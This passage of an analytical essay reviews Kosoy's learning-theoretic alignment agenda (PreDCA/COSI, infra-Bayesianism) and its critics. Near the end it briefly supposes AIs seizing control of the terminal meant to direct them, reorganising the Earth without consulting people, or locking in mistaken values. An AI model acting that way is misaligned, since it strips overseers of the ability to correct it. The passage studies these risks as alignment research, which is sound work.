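The copy function is a special case of a more general problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a combination of a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Someone who always eats the chocolate may like it and be good at getting what she likes, or may hate it and consistently do the opposite of what she wants.

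Even an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation cannot tell from this which reward function the person has. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function. An AI that tries to serve the person without further assumptions therefore risks at least half of the largest possible loss, whatever it does.

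Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't help to infer what a person wants from her behaviour. Any explanation of the behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce it, and some absurd explanations contain little else. In one, the person wants nothing and the planner simply produces the behaviour. In another, the person gets a reward for each action she takes. They argue that the sensible explanation is usually more complex than these absurd ones. The explanation that reverses both the person's values and her planner is about as simple as the sensible one.

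Kosoy thinks one can infer a utility function from a policy, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that contrived functions will typically fail her criterion. In the example above, the real goal scores 150. The copy function, which rewards whatever the user does, scores 0. A function under which the user wants nothing also scores about 0, because every policy does equally well. The reversed goal takes about 100 bits, like the real one, but nearly every random policy does better at it than the user does, so it scores about −100.

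This doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because the agency score counts something that their measure of simplicity leaves out. Using the score means assuming that people are better than chance at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that one needs a "normative assumption" of this kind, which observation alone cannot supply. Kosoy's assumption is reasonable and eliminates their most absurd examples.

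It does less well with ordinary human failings. Suppose a smoker wants to quit but never manages to. Adding a taste for smoking to the inferred goal might lengthen its description by 10 bits and make the smoker's behaviour 30 bits harder to match by chance. The score then rises by 20 bits, and the AI concludes that the smoker wants to smoke. Soto raised a similar concern about whole societies, that human biases might be too numerous and systematic for the theory to separate them from values.

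Kosoy has a partial answer, because her notion of a policy covers more than outward behaviour. She suggests that some of a person's inner mental life could count as input and output, as if the person were consulting a computer. The smoker's regret would then also be evidence. However, she doesn't know where the theory would draw the boundary of a human agent in practice, for example whether the outputs are muscle contractions or signals at the edge of the cortex.

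The AI also has to reconstruct what the user was like before the AI existed. A commenter asked what would happen if someone destroyed evidence about the past or planted false evidence. Soto replied that such interference leaves traces, and that an AI too weak to interpret them would probably also be too weak to be dangerous. The commenter wasn't convinced that enough traces would survive if someone blew up a lot of things at once.

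### How exact the answer can be

A high score for the real goal isn't enough if other goals score almost as well. If two utility functions score 150 and 149, the first gets only twice the weight of the second, and the futures that maximize them may be very different.

Kosoy hoped to prove that this ambiguity disappears for an ideal agent. She conjectured, roughly, that if the same policy is ideal for two computable utility functions, the functions agree, up to a change of scale, on any set of histories that share a long enough beginning. A later edit to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* reports that the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions may be true.

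The conjecture also assumed that the agent's prior was already known, which makes the problem easier than the one PreDCA faces. If the AI has to infer the user's beliefs as well, it may be unable to separate them from the user's values. Someone who takes no precautions against a flood may think a flood is unlikely or may not mind one. Doubling the probability and halving the stakes leads to the same choices. Kosoy proposes inferring the product of the two rather than each separately.

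Another difficulty is that Kosoy expects exact inference of an agent's goal only as the agent's intelligence approaches the ideal, and an ideal agent needs no help. In chess, for example, a weak player has more to gain from help than a perfect player, but the weak player's moves reveal the goal less precisely. Kosoy acknowledges that errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of pursuing it more competently.

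She proposes giving the AI an advantage that doesn't depend on knowing the goal better. The AI could have more actions and observations than the user, but she finds this disappointing because she wants the AI to think better too. She prefers a model in which both can run programs to help them decide, and the AI has the faster computer. This explains how the AI could outperform its user, but it doesn't limit the damage from a slightly wrong goal.

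In 2022 she suggested that one could probably settle any remaining ambiguity arbitrarily, or else choose cautiously among the candidates. Choosing cautiously seems much better, because goals that fit a person's ordinary life equally well can lead to very different results when a powerful AI pursues them in situations no person has ever been in.

### Do humans have utility functions at all?

Everything so far assumes that the user has a utility function, but many people object that humans don't have one. Behavioural economists have documented many ways our choices are inconsistent. We also want different things at different times, and a person may be better described as several agents with conflicting goals.

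Kosoy finds the evidence from behavioural economics unconvincing. She suspects much of it doesn't replicate. She also notes that people who learn about a bias often try to correct it, which suggests the bias was never part of what they wanted. She would rather attribute biased behaviour to limited computing power, limited information or noise.

She also argues that the objection undermines itself, because asking whether an AI is aligned, or which AI we should build, assumes that we have more or less well-defined values. She compares a person's utility function to the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers can use even though there is no exact physical definition of which particles belong to the sun. Similarly, a utility function might be only approximately defined, and the AI would then need to infer it only approximately.

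A commenter disputed this last step in 2022, seeing no reason why an incoherent mind should leave the AI more room for error. If a person consists of several subagents, what the person wants may depend on how the subagents would settle their conflicts. Or the person may have preferences about which preferences to keep, and may arrive at a coherent set only after long reflection. In both cases, what the person wants could be quite precise and much harder to find than the goal of a single consistent agent.

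Kosoy replied that rational subagents would tend to bargain their way to a single utility function, which the AI could then infer in the usual way. She accepts that the framework may need to model conflicting or changing preferences explicitly, but wants to understand the simple case first, which is sensible. However, her argument that alignment presupposes values shows only that we must have values of some kind. It doesn't show that they form a single utility function, or that the function with the highest agency score is the one a person would endorse after reflection.

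## Computational cost, distance from machine learning and the value of the theory

Even with a flawless definition of the user and the user's goal, PreDCA would require computations that nobody knows how to perform. Critics also doubt that a theory this abstract will be relevant to the AI systems people actually build.

### Why the ideal agent is out of reach

AIXI's prior covers every computable environment, and no computer can evaluate it. One fix is to limit the time or memory that programs in the prior may use. Kosoy explains in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that this typically produces agents that a computer could run in principle but not in any reasonable time.

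Efficient methods exist for much simpler hypotheses. A common kind is the Markov decision process, in which the world is in one of a list of states and each action moves it to another state with fixed probabilities. Planning takes more computation as the list grows. This is a serious limitation because a world of 100 objects, each of which can be in 10 conditions, has 10^100 states. Kosoy adds that these classes of hypotheses usually lack any preference for simplicity, and that the known methods require every mistake to be reversible.

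Irreversible mistakes, which learning theorists call traps, rule out the usual learning guarantees. Suppose an agent must make an irreversible choice between two doors. One leads to a reward of 1 per day forever and the other to nothing, and the agent does not know which is which. If it picks the left door with probability p, it loses an average of 1 − p per day if the reward is behind the left door, and p per day if it is behind the right. One of these losses is at least a half, and the agent cannot reduce it by learning, because it cannot change its choice.

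An agent with a prior can still aim for the best average result, but traps make even an approximately optimal plan NP-hard to find, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known fast general method. This is true even when the agent considers only a few hypotheses and none of them involve chance. NP-hardness doesn't rule out cruder approximations, and Kosoy also suggests that an agent could start from actions known to be safe and use them to discover others. Matolcsi considers traps the most serious defect of AIXI as a realistic model, and infra-Bayesianism doesn't try to remove it.

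IBP adds computation of its own because its bridge transform works with sets of possible output assignments. Even ten programs with yes-or-no outputs have 1,024 possible assignments and more than 10^308 sets of them. A clever method might avoid listing the sets, but Kosoy and Appel left the transform's computational complexity as an open question in 2021.

### What to optimise and how

Kosoy's main reply is that PreDCA specifies a function to optimise, and a feasible algorithm may approximate it without carrying out the steps in the specification. Similarly, learning algorithms in small Markov decision processes can approach the performance of an ideal Bayesian agent without tracking every hypothesis or calculating the exact update.

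For this to work in the real world, some class of hypotheses has to be rich enough to describe the world and still allow efficient learning and planning. Kosoy finds it plausible that deep learning already exploits such a class. She told Soto that deep learning has theoretical guarantees that nobody has identified yet. Researchers would have to find out what they are and modify deep learning to get the guarantees they want, or invent a different algorithm.

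The success of deep learning is good evidence that a rich and feasible class exists for prediction. It is weaker evidence that one exists for PreDCA. A network that learns to predict text is given the right answer after every guess, but no sensor measures how well the AI is serving its user, since the user may care about things neither of them will observe. Kosoy notes that unobserved rewards make learning harder, even in a world without traps. She also lists PreDCA's unusual objective among the reasons it might need more computation than an unaligned AI.

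She plans to approach feasibility in stages. The first models may be merely computable, or even uncomputable. Later ones must run in a reasonable amount of memory, and then in a reasonable amount of time. An intermediate goal is a design that people could implement in a utopian scenario, such as one where all research on AI capabilities stopped and they had 100 years to work.

### What the guarantees add

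Infra-Bayesianism was supposed to give guarantees where classical learning theory gives none, so its results in those cases are a fair test of the programme. Matolcsi examined them in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a technical companion to his February 2023 review.

A classical guarantee ensures low regret in every environment that the agent considers possible. Matolcsi shows how little this implies about any other environment. Suppose one action always has a loss of 0 and another always has a loss of 1, and the agent considers only environments whose observations are independent random draws. A policy could take the action with loss 1 while the observations alternate perfectly between 0 and 1, then switch permanently to the other action once the pattern breaks. If the observations are coin flips, its expected total loss is 2, which is negligible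 over a long life, so the policy satisfies the guarantee. But in an environment where the observations always alternate, the policy incurs a loss of 1 at every step.

Adding environments with simple repeating patterns fixes this example, but Matolcsi builds another from the square-free numbers (those not divisible by any square above 1). He admits that such policies are contrived and that training might never produce one, but a guarantee is meant to exclude them without relying on that.

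Infra-Bayesianism has a natural answer to both examples. The agent can consider the hypothesis that the first action has a loss of 0 and the other a loss of 1, whatever the observations are. Both sequences are compatible with this hypothesis, so a policy with low regret under it cannot keep taking the second action in either case.

The protection is limited, though. Suppose a bad observation also carries a loss of 2 and a good one carries none. Under the hypothesis that observations may be anything, the agent can guarantee only that it loses no more than 2 per turn, because every observation might be bad. If only half of them are bad, an agent that always plays the action with a loss of 1 loses another 1 on average from the observations. It meets the guarantee but loses 1 more per turn than it needs to. Avoiding this requires a narrower hypothesis that also constrains the observations.

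Matolcsi called the provable general guarantees about infra-Bayesian agents "pretty weak", though he thought the theory might be getting closer to an answer. In his broader review, he wrote that he had expected solutions to much of the problem because the formulas looked imposing. He found many definitions and some conjectures, but very few theorems showing that infra-Bayesian agents have a desirable property that AIXI lacks. He didn't blame Kosoy, since basically two people had worked on a hard problem for a few years.

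He did credit the theory with handling Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box with money only if it foresees that the agent will leave a second box alone. Kosoy argues that this is a real advance for agents that have to learn. An infra-Bayesian agent provably settles on the best strategy in some repeated games of this kind where a classical learning agent never does. The proof assumes, roughly, that the predictor's behaviour doesn't depend on what the agent would do in situations that have no chance of arising.

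A commenter objected that the theory gets this result by assigning infinite utility to cases where the predictor is wrong, so that the agent ignores them. The commenter argued that one could just as well exclude those cases by hand. Kosoy answered that a later version of the mathematics doesn't need the infinite utility. She also acknowledged that the infra-Bayesian criterion describes what a good algorithm should achieve and isn't an algorithm.

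### Napoleon and the ideal agent

Matolcsi's deeper doubt is whether ideal agents tell us much about real ones, though sometimes they do. For example, a perfect chess player would never fall for the four-move scholar's mate, so we can correctly guess that Garry Kasparov and the chess program AlphaZero wouldn't either, without studying how either chooses moves.

But he expects the first AI capable of defeating humanity to be much further from any ideal, more like a Napoleon who can copy himself on an immense scale. He doubts that British generals would have predicted Napoleon better if they had understood the difference between Bayesian and infra-Bayesian maximisers. Kosoy guesses that it will still be useful to think of real systems as approximate infra-Bayesian agents.

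The Napoleon argument is strongest against using the theory to predict AIs that other people build. PreDCA is a proposal for building a different kind of AI, so its defenders can reply that they would choose a design the theory describes. Matolcsi answers that he expects training methods nobody understands to produce a transformative AI before anyone has a method they do understand.

### Results since the review

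Appel and Kosoy's 2025 paper on regret bounds addresses part of Matolcsi's complaint. In their setting, each of the agent's models assigns a set of probability distributions to each decision, as in infra-Bayesianism generally. The paper extends the decision-estimation coefficient to this setting. This coefficient measures how well an agent can balance the immediate loss from a decision against the information the decision brings. In the classical theory, the coefficient nearly determines how fast an agent can learn in a wide range of problems.

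This makes infra-Bayesianism a more serious learning theory, but the agents in it are still outside observers who make decisions and see results. The paper doesn't supply the missing learning theory for IBP, and a regret bound doesn't by itself provide a fast algorithm.

*Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) gives algorithms that predict the next symbol of a sequence and proves that they run efficiently and make few mistakes when the sequence is simple in a particular sense. One measure of simplicity is the size of the smallest straight-line program, a list of rules that each join two strings already built. If the smallest program has m rules and the sequence has n symbols, the algorithm makes at most a constant times m log n mistakes. For example, starting from "ab", thirty rules that each double the previous string produce more than two billion symbols, and the bound is a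 constant times about 1,000.

The other measure uses a machine that reads the digits of a position and outputs the symbol at that position. In the Thue–Morse sequence, which begins 01101001, a symbol is 1 if its position written in binary has an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise, so a machine with two states can compute it. The bound on mistakes grows with the square of log n, so going from a million symbols to a trillion only quadruples it.

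Kosoy described the paper as the first major step towards closing the gap between theory and practical algorithms, which she regards as the most serious criticism of her agenda. She said that every earlier model in the agenda was either a simple toy or computationally infeasible. She also suggested that these measures of simplicity might explain why deep learning generalises so well, an idea that experiments could test.

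This work on predicting deterministic sequences is still a long way from PreDCA. The sequences contain no randomness, and the predictor takes no actions and has no goals. If one symbol in a hundred flipped at random, the straight-line program would have to record thousands of exceptions in a sequence of a million symbols, and the bound would grow accordingly. When asked how the method would perform on text, Kosoy said she hadn't tried it and called the deterministic setting a toy model. She sees no barrier in principle to extending the results to random processes, then to agents that pursue rewards, and eventually to IBP.

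### A modified objective for language models

In a 2025 discussion of ideas by the alignment researcher Abram Demski, a commenter suggested a much shorter route from infra-Bayesianism to practice. The commenter couldn't see what infra-Bayesianism would add to the initial training of language models, which already teaches them to predict very well. The commenter thought a version that could compete with these models would probably change the later stage, when developers train a model to act as an agent. Developers might modify the training objective, or the software around the model, to make it more cautious in unfamiliar situations. Most of the theorems wouldn't carry over, leaving only a general pessimism under uncertainty.

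Kosoy replied that she doesn't usually see safer language-model agents as a viable route to aligned AI. She declined to discuss rough implementations of infra-Bayesianism in public because she thought doing so could be hazardous. The commenter accepted this but pointed out that the conversation could go no further. Her caution may be justified, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether the theory has near-term uses.

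She said in the same exchange that no method was likely to make much difference within two years, and that more than fifteen years probably remained. Her preference for finishing the theory first depends heavily on that estimate.

### Who can follow the mathematics

adamShimi (2021), in *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, praised Kosoy and Appel's intuitive explanations but found the original posts very dense and hard to understand fully. Two years later, Matolcsi reported Kosoy's estimate that three people in the world fully understood them. He had a background in pure mathematics and had spent more than three months on a fellowship with her, and he didn't count himself as close to a detailed understanding. IBP is harder still. Its basic objects include probability distributions over sets of distributions over sets of sets, and Matolcsi struggled to calculate even the simplest examples. Introductions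 such as *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* and Kosoy's recorded lectures have since made the subject easier to enter.

He advised newcomers to choose a problem and attempt their own theory before studying hers. He thought a fresh attempt might do as well, since infra-Bayesianism had produced so few results.

Better teaching might not resolve another critic's complaint. This critic was already puzzled by questions such as whether logic or physics comes first, and accepted that IBP gives consistent answers to them. But the critic couldn't work from those questions to the theory, and saw no reason to believe that the universe really contains an assignment of outputs to programs alongside its physical state, so still considered IBP "a plausible guess".

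Kosoy said that writing such a path was a job for someone else. She judges a philosophical claim by whether it supports an elegant mathematical theory that meets reasonable requirements and fits with other well-established theories. She also considers explaining people's intuitions useful evidence, but noisy because of human psychology. As an example of what IBP can do, she offered an interpretation of quantum mechanics in which the universe selects measurement outcomes with the usual probabilities while running as little computation as possible.

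These standards are reasonable for choosing which theory to develop, but a wrong theory can also be elegant and consistent, so they are too weak for deciding what to build into a powerful AI.

### The case for theory

Kosoy holds that a proof that a design is aligned would reduce the problem to checking the proof's assumptions. She argues that experiments alone are not enough, because without a theory nobody can be confident that their results will hold for larger systems or new kinds of algorithm. Even without calculations, a theory improves intuition, just as knowing what heat and work are makes it easier to think about engines.

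She also argues that any gap in our understanding of agency is dangerous. If an AI lacks the feature we don't understand, it is probably too weak to protect humanity from other AIs. If it has the feature, it is probably misaligned, because alignment is a small target and a feature we can't explain is likely to make us miss it. The first half of this argument assumes that a safe AI must be powerful enough to defend everyone. Someone who hopes to rely on weaker systems, or on an international halt to AI development, can reject that assumption.

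Reviewers of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* on LessWrong disagreed about its practical value. One liked the agenda but thought this kind of work was overrated as a way to reduce existential risk, compared with agendas that rely on automating research. Another asked what the automated researchers would work on, and suggested that Kosoy's list of problems might be one of the main answers.

The second reviewer has a point, since automation makes a list of well-posed problems more valuable. But automation would help more with some parts of PreDCA than with others. A machine can check that a theorem follows from a definition of "user", but someone still has to judge whether the definition picks out the right person.

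### Acting on the theory

Soto objected that PreDCA relies entirely on one mathematical formalisation of what the AI should do. He granted that if it worked, the AI would probably leave many decisions to future generations, in line with the user's values. But he feared that the AI might still mistake some of our civilisation's quirks for values and so permanently affect the future.

Kosoy replied that she doesn't consider lock-in a meaningful concern. As Soto understood her, only satisfying one's current preferences matters, which may include humanity's long-term flourishing, and keeping the future open has no separate value. He thought most effective altruists would disagree, and she answered that most of them are confused about ethics. Her reply holds if the AI infers those preferences correctly, but Soto was also worried about what happens if it doesn't.

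Matolcsi distrusts any plan to put a maximising AI in charge of the world. If an AI discovered that random fluctuations will produce conscious brains long after the stars burn out, he would want it to tell people and let them decide what to do, and he would be alarmed if it reorganised the Earth in response. He therefore prefers work on corrigibility (AI that accepts correction) and on short-term, local goals. Kosoy considers corrigibility an unnatural concept that is especially hard to formalise, although weak versions may be feasible. She agreed with Matolcsi that his objections to IBP might prove entirely correct, and thought working out the mathematics was the best way to find out.

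*The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* counts PreDCA, under its newer name COSI, among the attempts to specify exactly how an AI should relate to the person it serves. Every such attempt its author knows of seems to get something wrong. For instance, an AI that serves whoever controls a certain terminal may seize the terminal and serve itself. PreDCA answers that example by considering only the user as he or she was before the AI had any influence. The post's other worry, which is harder to answer, is that very few people understand COSI's assumptions well enough to question them. The author hoped that Kosoy and Appel wouldn't decide on their own that they had solved alignment and build a superintelligence.

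Kosoy replied for herself and CORAL, adding that Appel might see it differently. She does hope to build a superintelligence based on COSI or a successor, but only under four conditions:

1. The theory is much more developed.
2. Theoretical work has reduced the assumptions to a simple core, explored their consequences in detail and connected them to physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology.
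3. Researchers have built scaled-down models and examined them with interpretability tools derived from the theory.
4. Waiting for stronger evidence is no longer feasible, because other projects are about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refuse to coordinate on a pause.

She invited criticism from other researchers and promised to vocally support a global moratorium that would also bind CORAL. Without a moratorium, she won't commit to waiting for "a global academic consensus that will never come".

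The fourth condition is a real restraint, because it commits CORAL to keep testing as long as there is time. It also means that the decision would come in an emergency, when the people who built the system would have to judge whether they had met the other three conditions, and few outsiders could check.
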